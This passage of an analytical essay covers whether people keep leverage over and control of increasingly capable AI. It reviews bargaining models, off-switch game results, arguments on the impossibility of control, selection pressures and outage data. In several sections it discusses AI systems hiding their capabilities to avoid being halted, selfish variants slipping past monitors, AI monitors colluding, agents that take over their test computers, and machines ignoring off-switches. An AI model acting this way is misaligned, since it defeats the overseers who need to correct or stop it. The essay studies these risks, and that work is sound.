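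In the model, people and a single AI divide one unit of resources. AI independence runs from 0, where the AI produces nothing without people, to 1, where it produces just as much. Two shares matter to people. One is the share that makes them as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything but used it less productively. The other is the share that keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. An AI that cares nothing for people can do a deal that benefits both sides only if

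AI independence < 1 − the larger of those two shares.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. Under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, people then need 20% of the resources to be as well off as before. If a smaller share is enough to keep them working, AI independence (the share of its output that AI could produce alone) has to stay below 80% for them to get that much. An AI that could produce 70% of its output alone gains at most 30% from human help, so it could leave people between 20% and 30% and still be no worse off than working alone. At 85% independence, it would leave them no more than 15%, and they would be worse off than before AI even without violence.

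This is the most useful reply to the argument from comparative advantage. Comparative advantage shows that people add something to what AI produces, but the inequality is about whether they add enough to pay for what they need. Competition between AI systems for human partners can raise people's share to the full value of their help, but no higher.

Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that people end up better off. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get by walking away if that is more. If 5% of the resources is enough to keep them working and they would have even less if talks failed, they end up with about a third of their welfare before AI, even if the AI couldn't produce anything without them. On the path Mohseni uses as an illustration, where people need a third of the resources, exchange stops making them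 better off when AI independence reaches about 34%. A deal good for both sides remains possible until 67%, but after about 34% the AI has too much bargaining power to offer it.

People have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Against the fully independent AI in the example, they would need to be able to destroy more than 20% of what it could produce. A threat like Salib and Goldstein's "Dead Hand" might achieve this for a while. But a loss of 25 units is a quarter of the AI's output when it produces 100 and only 2.5% when it produces 1,000. The AI would also do better if there were no people to threaten it, so the peace would depend on deterrence rather than mutual benefit.

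### How much an AI would have to care

Once neither kind of leverage is left, people can be better off than before AI only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. Mohseni calls this weight *alignment*. It ranges from 0, where the AI pursues only its own goal, to 1, where it pursues only people's welfare. Capability is how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources.

Human welfare before AI is about 0.63 on the model's scale. A fully independent AI with a capability of 10 gives up 2 units of its goal if it leaves people their 20%. It does so willingly only if the weight it puts on people is more than about 0.76. At a capability of 100, it gives up 20 units, and the weight has to exceed 0.97. These are the minimum weights for any bargain. The last column of the table gives the weight required if the AI has practically all the bargaining power. The figures follow from Mohseni's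 formulas, with human productivity at five times its earlier level in the first three rows.

| Capability | Share people need | Minimum weight on human welfare, any bargain | Weight needed if the AI has practically all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 100, with people ten times as productive again | 2% | 0.76 | 0.84 |

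The numbers depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal, so 0.97 has no meaning outside the model. The rise towards 1 assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that as the AI grows more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values, with and without this assumption. About 42% of the combinations required a weight of at least 0.9 when the goal was insatiable, and none did when it wasn't. Those shares reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the required weight depends heavily on what future systems will want.

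### Getting from dependence to independence

In the model, people can also stop AI development before their position gets worse, and the *commitment problem* may lead them to do so. In one example the AI's capability rises from 2 in the first period to 100 in the second, and Mohseni tries many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. If the AI gives no weight to people, they stop development in 65% of the combinations, even though both sides could have done better by continuing. If it gives them a weight of 0.8, they stop in 86%, because the more caring AI treats them better in the first period and they have more to lose. The problem disappears only at a weight of about 0.995. Mohseni concludes that people should set up ways of binding AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because any arrangement made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining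 power.

People also need to know when to stop, which is hard if capable systems hide their ability. Suppose being allowed to continue has a value of 100 to a system, and tests expose 30% of the systems that hide their ability. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 70, so a system gains from it if the drawbacks are smaller than that. This is true whether the system's aims are good or bad, so catching a system hiding its ability does not show that it is misaligned. The result depends on people halting any system they know to be highly capable, and on such systems being rare enough that people trust a poor test score. Mohseni therefore advises against making capability the only ground for a halt.

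Even an AI that cares about people may not last. Developers copy, alter and retire AI systems, and Mohseni assumes that variants which keep more resources spread faster. If caring variants leave people 20% of the resources, a selfish variant gains a 20% advantage by leaving them nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is only 15%, so selfish variants still spread. If the monitors take 60%, the expected penalty rises to 30% and selfish variants die out.

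Using AI systems as monitors adds a danger, because selfish systems don't report each other. In the example with the 30% penalty, the caring variants win only if selfish ones start out as less than a third of the population, because above that detection is too weak to stop the selfish ones from taking over.

This part of the argument is less certain for today's systems, which spread because developers release them and customers pay for them. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a model as a penalty, and accepts that the process is more like animal breeding than natural selection. Breeders can favour variants that keep less for themselves, if they can identify them.

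### Whose help the AI needs

AI could need human help without every person having leverage. Suppose a data centre needs technicians and a thousand equally good ones live nearby. Each can bargain only until another offers to do the job for less, so in the model they all end up with what they would get without a deal. A company that makes a machine nobody else can make has far more leverage. The technicians could have as much if they formed a union that nobody could undercut.

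Mohseni considers a case in which 5% of people control what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, this elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. When the AI is only half independent, the other 95% already need it to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 to stay better off. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more if talks failed. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would need no alignment at half independence. Controlling the supply of chips could therefore preserve human leverage over AI and still do little for most people, much as Davidson expected of a world in which a few owners stay in charge.

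### Could the weaker partner survive anyway?

Biology has many lasting partnerships between unequal partners. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that safely enter the mouths of larger ones to clean them. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria and have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner lasts either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it gained another way to do their essential work. In the United States, most horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. These examples suggest that a long partnership gives no protection once the need has gone, though they can't show how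 often AI would discard people. People could also survive as farm animals do, on terms set by someone else, as Butler described in 1863.

A more promising objection is that AI may make the economy so large that a tiny share of it could support everyone in comfort. In the last row of the table, where human productivity grows as fast as AI capability, people need only 2% of the resources and the weight required stays at 0.76. Mohseni accepts that growth can let the same amount of care from an AI do more for people. But an AI that doesn't care about people still loses a little by leaving them 2%, and it gets nothing in return. People also need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

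Barnett makes the related objection that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, the end of the partnership would leave them as well off as before AI, though no better. But an AI can harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for energy and land. People may also value being able to correct the AI, in addition to their comfort. For that they need an AI that accepts correction, and Mohseni shows that this takes some alignment even when the AI's goals are modest.

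Law might still protect people after their work has lost its value. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that people could live on income from what they own, as pensioners do, if people and AI systems accept the same laws. Pensioners live safely among younger and stronger people who could take their savings, but the judges and police who protect them are people who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law for people with no leverage. If AI systems did, people's safety would depend on whether those systems cared about them or had built-in limits, and either would be a form of alignment.

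Mohseni's answer may be too pessimistic because it treats AI as a single party for most of the argument. Many AI systems that traded with one another would need property law themselves, and robbing people might make every other owner fear for their own property. A case that Salib and Goldstein cite in a footnote only partly supports this objection. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal because they could not recover what an imprisoned debtor owed them. The seizures damaged the country's trade, but the Inquisition continued them.

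## Whether people can keep control of machines more capable than they are

Once AI systems no longer need people, people will be safe only if the systems have aims that suit people or if people can still correct and stop the systems. Less capable people sometimes control more capable ones. For example, a board of directors can dismiss an engineer whose work none of its members could do, but its control over her depends on her needing her salary and being unable to disable the board. Nobody knows whether people could keep similar control over machines that surpass them at nearly everything, though some writers think they can prove this is impossible.

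### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Computer scientists usually check that a problem can be solved before they spend years on it. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complains that nobody has checked whether AI can be controlled. He considers the hardest case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it is far more capable than any person.

Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has decided he would benefit from exercise. At each stage the passenger has less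 say, and his safety depends more on the car's judgement. Yampolskiy concludes that a superintelligent AI could protect people or obey them, but that nobody can guarantee both.

His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" An AI can obey this order only by disobeying it, so no AI can follow it. This is true, but a human employee couldn't follow it either, and a manager doesn't lose control of an employee by giving a contradictory order. Likewise, an AI that does nothing when it receives such an order is still under control if people can correct and stop it.

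Yampolskiy also relies on a theorem from control theory that the simplest fully successful controller of a system must contain a model of that system. He thinks people couldn't control a mind far beyond their own because they couldn't model it. But they may not need full success. A zookeeper can keep a tiger behind a fence without predicting which way it will pace. A superintelligent AI would be harder to contain because, unlike the tiger, it could study how its confinement works.

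At most, these arguments show that control can't be perfect. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully check and control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, and that a more capable system with limited independence could be useful and carry only limited risk. But he argues that partial safety is not enough when everyone's survival is at stake. That worry is fair if control has to last. A 1% chance each year of permanently losing control adds up to about 63% over a century, while a 0.01% chance adds up to only about 1%. Control is imperfect in both cases, so proving that it can't be perfect doesn't establish the yearly risk, which matters most.

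### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers a more rigorous proof. It starts from the *halting problem*, which is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can give the right answer in every case.

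To see why, suppose somebody has written a tester that is always right. A programmer could then write a new program that reads the text of any program and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. The new program runs forever if the result is "it stops", and stops if the result is "it runs forever". When the new program is given its own text, either result will be wrong, so a tester that is always right cannot exist.

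Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to harm. Suppose there were a perfect test for whether a program will harm people. For any program, one could write another that first runs it in isolation and then does something harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam. The new program causes harm only if the original stops, so a perfect harm test would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Since a superintelligent machine could run any program, they conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain it.

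The proof rules out a single test that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that even the halting problem can be solved for some inputs. For example, a program that only counts to a thousand will obviously stop. An inspector could also refuse to run any program that she can't show to be safe. She would reject many harmless programs, but the proof doesn't imply that she would ever approve a harmful one. To get her approval, engineers would have to build systems that she could check.

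To illustrate how hard it is to predict what programs will do, Alfonseca and colleagues describe a puzzle about programs with only five internal states. At the time, nobody could prove whether about 40 of them would ever stop. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled every one with a computer-checked proof. This did not contradict Turing's theorem, which does not apply to individual programs.

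Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers. They think this won't help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty has to take in the whole state of the world. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that their theorem doesn't prove. Verifying a present-day AI model would be much harder than verifying a train scheduler, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person wrote.

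Engineers can sometimes verify something simpler than the AI system itself. If an AI system chooses the doses for a hospital's drug pumps, a small program inside each pump can block any dose above a fixed limit, however capable the system is. This protects patients from an overdose through the pump, but not if the system persuades a nurse to replace it.

### Only one chance to get it right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known pessimists about AI, once criticised arguments of this kind. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he objects that calling safe superintelligence impossible is a claim about every mind that anyone could design, which a single counterexample would refute. He also said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and the chance to fail without penalty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky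 and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that humanity will have neither.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have little idea what a modern AI system will pursue in situations it never met in training, because they adjust billions of numbers until its answers score well rather than writing down its aims. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might pursue something that accompanied helpfulness in training but has little to do with it once the AI has more options.

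A poor match between training and aims would matter less if developers could notice it and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can do this only while AI is too weak to win a conflict. Once it is strong enough, they would have no chance to try again after a serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. A superintelligent AI would also behave differently from the weaker systems developers had tested, just as space differs from a laboratory. They conclude that nobody should build one with anything like present methods.

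The comparison with evolution is less convincing than the one with the probe because developers, unlike evolution, have a goal and can test a system, look inside it and retrain it. It is unclear how much this helps. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that developers who penalise cheating sometimes get models that cheat more cleverly. Even so, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they will be more careful. One can therefore accept much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about training without sharing their near-certainty about how it ends.

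Their argument also depends on a fairly sudden change from systems too weak to win to systems strong enough to do so. If ability grew in small steps, each generation would provide evidence about the next. But that evidence would be weak if a system could behave well until it was strong enough to win.

### LeCun's answer that people will set the goals

Yann LeCun agrees that AI will surpass people, and writes in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* that there is "no doubt" it will one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain. But he thinks the wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. People have it to varying degrees because of the kind of animal they are, and machines won't have it unless people put it there. Shibu (2025), in *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*, reported that in March 2025 he compared the future relationship between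 people and AI to that of a boss and staff. He had not changed his mind by the autumn of 2026, when Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents.

Stuart Russell's short reply, about a robot sent to fetch coffee, appeals to instrumental pressure: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

LeCun's answer is a design he calls objective-driven AI. Before it acts, the system uses a model of the world to predict the result of each possible plan. It discards every plan that would break a safety rule and picks the remaining plan that comes closest to its goal. In Crest Africa, LeCun gives "don't run people over" as an example of such a rule and compares these built-in objectives to animal instincts. A coffee robot built this way could have a rule against interfering with its off-switch, and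 would never choose a plan it expected to break that rule.

LeCun admits that the design could fail, according to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*. People might write the objectives badly, or the system might wrongly predict the effects of its actions. The coffee robot might leave its off-switch alone but lock the kitchen door, because nobody thought to write a rule about doors. LeCun says that engineers could find and fix such mistakes. For a very capable system, he is assuming part of what he needs to show, since engineers can fix a mistake only if the system lets them.

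LeCun's assurance also applies to a kind of AI that hardly exists yet. In an earlier interview reprinted by AIPressRoom, he said nobody had demonstrated the design. 鉅亨網 cites a model from March 2026 as the best example so far of the world-modelling part. That model is tiny by current standards and succeeded 96% of the time at a simple control task. The agents companies sell run on large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun told the same outlet that these models are inherently unsafe and that he doesn't think anyone can make them reliable.

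Yann LeCun sounded calmer about language models in Seoul in October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. He also said that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many separate fields. He is therefore confident about the near future mostly because he thinks today's systems are too weak to take over, and he relies on people setting the goals only for the distant future.

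### Why a machine might leave its off-switch alone

Russell accepts that people will choose machines' goals but doubts that they can write them down correctly. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), he and his co-authors work out when such a machine would let a person switch it off.

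In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A robot that is off produces a value of 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10 to her. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and she judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, so it waits and uses her decision about the off-switch as information about whether the action is good.

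People make mistakes, however. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

With a 10% error rate this is 5, still much better than 2. At 40% it is exactly 2, so waiting has no advantage, and above 40% the robot would serve her better by ignoring her.

The table repeats the same calculation as the robot becomes more confident. Only the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good changes, while the gain and the loss stay at 10.

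| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | waiting never pays |

When gains and losses are equal, the robot has a reason to wait for a person's decision only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is certain of its goal and of what its action will do gains nothing by waiting, even if the person is always right, and it loses something if she is ever wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, as an example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. If AI became far more capable than adults, it might have the same reason to disregard them.

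Larger possible losses make the result more encouraging. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting at once is now worth −0.1 on average (9.9 − 10), while waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth about 7.9. Waiting remains the best choice until the person errs almost half the time. So even a very capable machine would have a good reason to consult people before doing anything that might be disastrous, as long as it gave some weight to the chance that it had misjudged what they want.

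A robot that is too sure of itself may ignore people, but one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how designers have to balance the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an unsure robot loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, which suggests that the balance will be harder to strike for more capable systems.

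The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only way to learn what she wants. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds the problem that each side may see things the other can't. Suppose an AI system running a hospital's pharmacy has seen a test result that the doctor hasn't. It might expect her to block a treatment she would want if she knew the result, and so go ahead without asking. This can happen even if the doctor reasons perfectly from what she knows. Some simple attempts to make the AI more willing to wait can have the opposite effect.

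Other researchers would make accepting correction a goal in itself, so that it didn't depend on the AI's doubts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference and a working off-switch above the AI's task, and proves that an agent with these priorities accepts correction in a version of the hospital-type game. This avoids the problem of overconfidence, but the proof assumes an agent that already has the right priorities, and developers would still have to train one. Christiano has suggested that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce a stable willingness to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human power to override an AI is an obstacle to almost any goal the AI might have, yet it calls systems designed in this way the strongest reply to its own argument.

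### Natural selection or domestication?

Developers who know how to build an obedient machine may still find that a less obedient one sells better. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will shape AI much as evolution shapes animals. Natural selection requires individuals to differ, pass on their features and leave different numbers of successors. AI systems meet these conditions because developers release many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that do badly.

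Hendrycks expects this process to favour what he calls selfish traits, which increase the influence of AI at people's expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people develop AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. Each new model is more useful and easier to sell, but people have less control over what goes on inside it.

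The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more intelligent planning guides it, the less reason there is to expect selfish results. In the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, those that fight for food and mates often leave more young, but a farmer choosing which animals to breed often picks the docile ones. Developers and customers want AI that is useful and obedient, so even fierce competition between companies could favour tame machines. The same point counted against Butler's fear of machines bred for usefulness.

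In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls real natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and one that works in computers as well as in living things. He thinks the argument behind Russell's coffee robot is much weaker, because it makes contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related. An article on Human Progress setting out his view warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. Hendrycks could agree with that warning. He and Boudry disagree mainly about how much control people have over the competition that is already happening.

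Breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the ones they would want on reflection. People who liked flat-faced dogs bred bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, if developers keep the models that users rate most highly, they may end up with models that flatter users, and if they keep those that pass safety tests, they may end up with models that are good at passing tests. As Mohseni's model of selection showed, selecting for restraint works only if monitors can tell restrained systems from the others. Customers may not even want restraint. An office manager may well choose an agent that pays refunds without asking over one that asks before each refund, because it saves her time.

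The comparison with farming also assumes that people remain the breeders. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors. If they also came to choose which designs to keep, selection could still be intelligent and carefully planned, but people's wishes would no longer guide it. Boudry and Friederich's reply is convincing as long as people make those choices and can see what they are choosing.

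### Controlling AI from the outside

People may be able to control a machine by limiting what it can do, even if they can't be sure of its aims. This is the main idea about control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people adapted, and because they think people can and should keep control of it.

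Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to losing control into two steps. First, AI gains power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, as it becomes more capable. Then it uses that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence often treat the first step as unavoidable and try to prevent the second by giving AI the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable but want to prevent those capabilities from giving it power.

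They argue that modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors and owe their far greater power to knowledge and tools. So they compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. They accept that chess is an exception, since a grandmaster can hardly improve on the computer's moves, but think few important tasks are like chess. They also make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

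More tasks have come to resemble chess since then. Christiano says that AI has already automated mathematics and expects it to automate AI research within a year or two. Comparing AI with people who use AI also assumes that their AI works for them. If it turns against them, its abilities don't make them stronger, so the comparison can't show that people will keep control.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods from engineering and computer security. They reject the idea that a person should approve every action, because that person would either slow everything down or end up approving whatever came in. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. The company could let the agent pay only approved suppliers, set a daily spending limit, and give staff two days to reverse each payment. An automatic cut-off could stop all payments if the total suddenly tripled. None of these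 measures requires anyone to know the agent's goals, and the company can use several at once in case one fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most careful and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media companies did much less about safety, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Market pressure therefore seems to work best against failures that are sudden and easy to trace, unlike a gradual loss of control. They also leave out military AI, where a government may fear its rivals' weapons more than its own mistakes.

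They respond to the danger of mistaken aims by arguing that AI would have to earn people's trust before it got much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat AI that only pretends to be trustworthy as an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it. This reasoning works well for ordinary products but less well for systems that can take access nobody gave them. Christiano and Wiblin write that in the 2026 hacking incident at OpenAI, agents that were still being tested took over the computers running the test.

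Critics also thought the essay made AI sound too ordinary. *AI is not normal technology* says the essay makes good points about slow adoption but understates AI's impact. In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan partly answered this criticism in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials even if AI discovers it in an afternoon. They want to reform institutions so that they can cope with AI, and they regard giving AI the right aims as only one of many defences. In their view, the most neglected defence is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from failures.

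They also take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, which the 2025 essay said would happen gradually if at all. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. This is useful evidence that AI could not yet do open-ended research by itself, but it is less useful for predicting how long that will last. AI can also speed up its developers' work well before it can replace them.

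Hospitals, courts and power grids take years to hand work over to AI, which limits how quickly it can gain power over them. This slowness is much less of a limit inside AI companies, which can put a new model to work on the day they finish it. Slow institutions also delay people's defences. If an AI system finds a way into the control software of a country's power stations, it may need only hours to use it, while the operators may need months to repair every station.

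## How far people and AI systems depend on each other today

Hospitals and courts have been slow to hand work to AI, but Anthropic handed over most of its programming in less than two years. How a handover affects control depends on how much harm would follow if the AI stopped doing the work. That harm is roughly the loss per day multiplied by the number of days until a substitute is working, so even a small daily loss matters if finding a substitute takes years.

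### Using AI and needing it

In 2025 most Americans of working age used AI, but few needed it much. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, a survey-based paper by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August of that year. Its use took up only 5.7% of all working hours and saved about 1.6% of them, or less than 40 minutes in a 40-hour week. If AI had become unavailable that summer, the average worker could have made up the lost time by staying late one evening a week. AI agents have spread since then, so the loss would probably be larger now.

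Even Anthropic's employees, who use AI heavily, could hand over only a little of their work completely. In a 2025 survey, they reported using Claude, the company's AI model, in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20%, according to Anthropic. They also said 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Some of that work was useful but optional, such as interactive charts, so the 27% figure overstates how much losing it would hurt.

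The company has since come to rely more on Claude. According to a securities filing in October 2026, Claude's share of code contributions rose from more than 80% in May to over 90% in September. This share doesn't show what would happen if Claude stopped, because the engineers who approve the code might be able to write it themselves, though more slowly.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how much more slowly researchers would work without coding agents. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents more than double a researcher's output in all of Kwa's models. A researcher who lost the agents would then lose at least half of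 that output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Outside the AI companies, the benefit was hard to find as recently as early 2025. METR asked experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. By early 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than before, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It also struggled to recruit programmers willing to do half their tasks without AI. Those who declined had come to prefer working with AI, but their reluctance doesn't show that they could no longer manage without it.

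### What happened when AI stopped working

The closest thing to a national experiment in working without ChatGPT took place in Italy in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks because of an order from the privacy regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere. An early version of their research found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. Their 2024 study, as summarised in *Beyond Code* (2025), found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, and less experienced programmers improved. ChatGPT was much less capable then, so the result is a poor guide to what a four-week stoppage would do now, but it does show how quickly people can go back to a way of working they gave up only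 recently.

A more recent study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), asked knowledge workers to do without language models for four days and keep a diary, then interviewed them. This exposed gaps in how they worked that nobody had noticed while the models were available. The study was too short to show whether people would learn to fill those gaps.

AI services now fail often enough to interrupt work. Ookla, which runs the fault-reporting site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and that Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the rise probably reflects Claude's growing popularity rather than worse reliability.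 Ookla based the usual number on the whole period, including early 2025, when hardly anybody reported problems with Claude. If a service's audience grows fast, complaints will pass ten times their old level even if each user has no more trouble than before.

When Claude went down briefly on 24 February 2026, a startup founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. He added, apparently seriously, that he had not typed a line of code in two months.

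When an AI model goes down, people usually switch to a rival, but on 3 September 2026 many of them couldn't. Lyon (2026), in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*, reported that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all seemed to be down that day. According to The AI Downside's blog post *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), the companies gave no clear cause. The services may share cloud computing or network suppliers, or users switching from one service may have overloaded the next. One of Claude's smaller models still worked, and so did many sessions that were already open. But a company that pays for ChatGPT and keeps Claude as a backup can't easily find out whether the same fault would stop both.

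The much larger failures of November 2026 were in ordinary computing systems. Between 11 and 17 November, faults hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the faults were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. AI may have contributed indirectly by forcing hurried repairs, which can cause new faults. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Senator Mark Warner argues that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that organisations have to repair many systems at once.

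The FAA's failure stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). Aviation's fallback is to stop flying. Eash Sundaram, a former JetBlue executive, says the same of a single airline in Skores's *IT outages are plaguing air travel. Here’s what to know* (2025): "The moment the airline doesn't have an IT system, they shut down the process." Stopping is expensive, but it keeps passengers safe, and it works because people can wait a day for a flight. A hospital or a water company can't pause this way, so it needs a fallback that keeps the service running.

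### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

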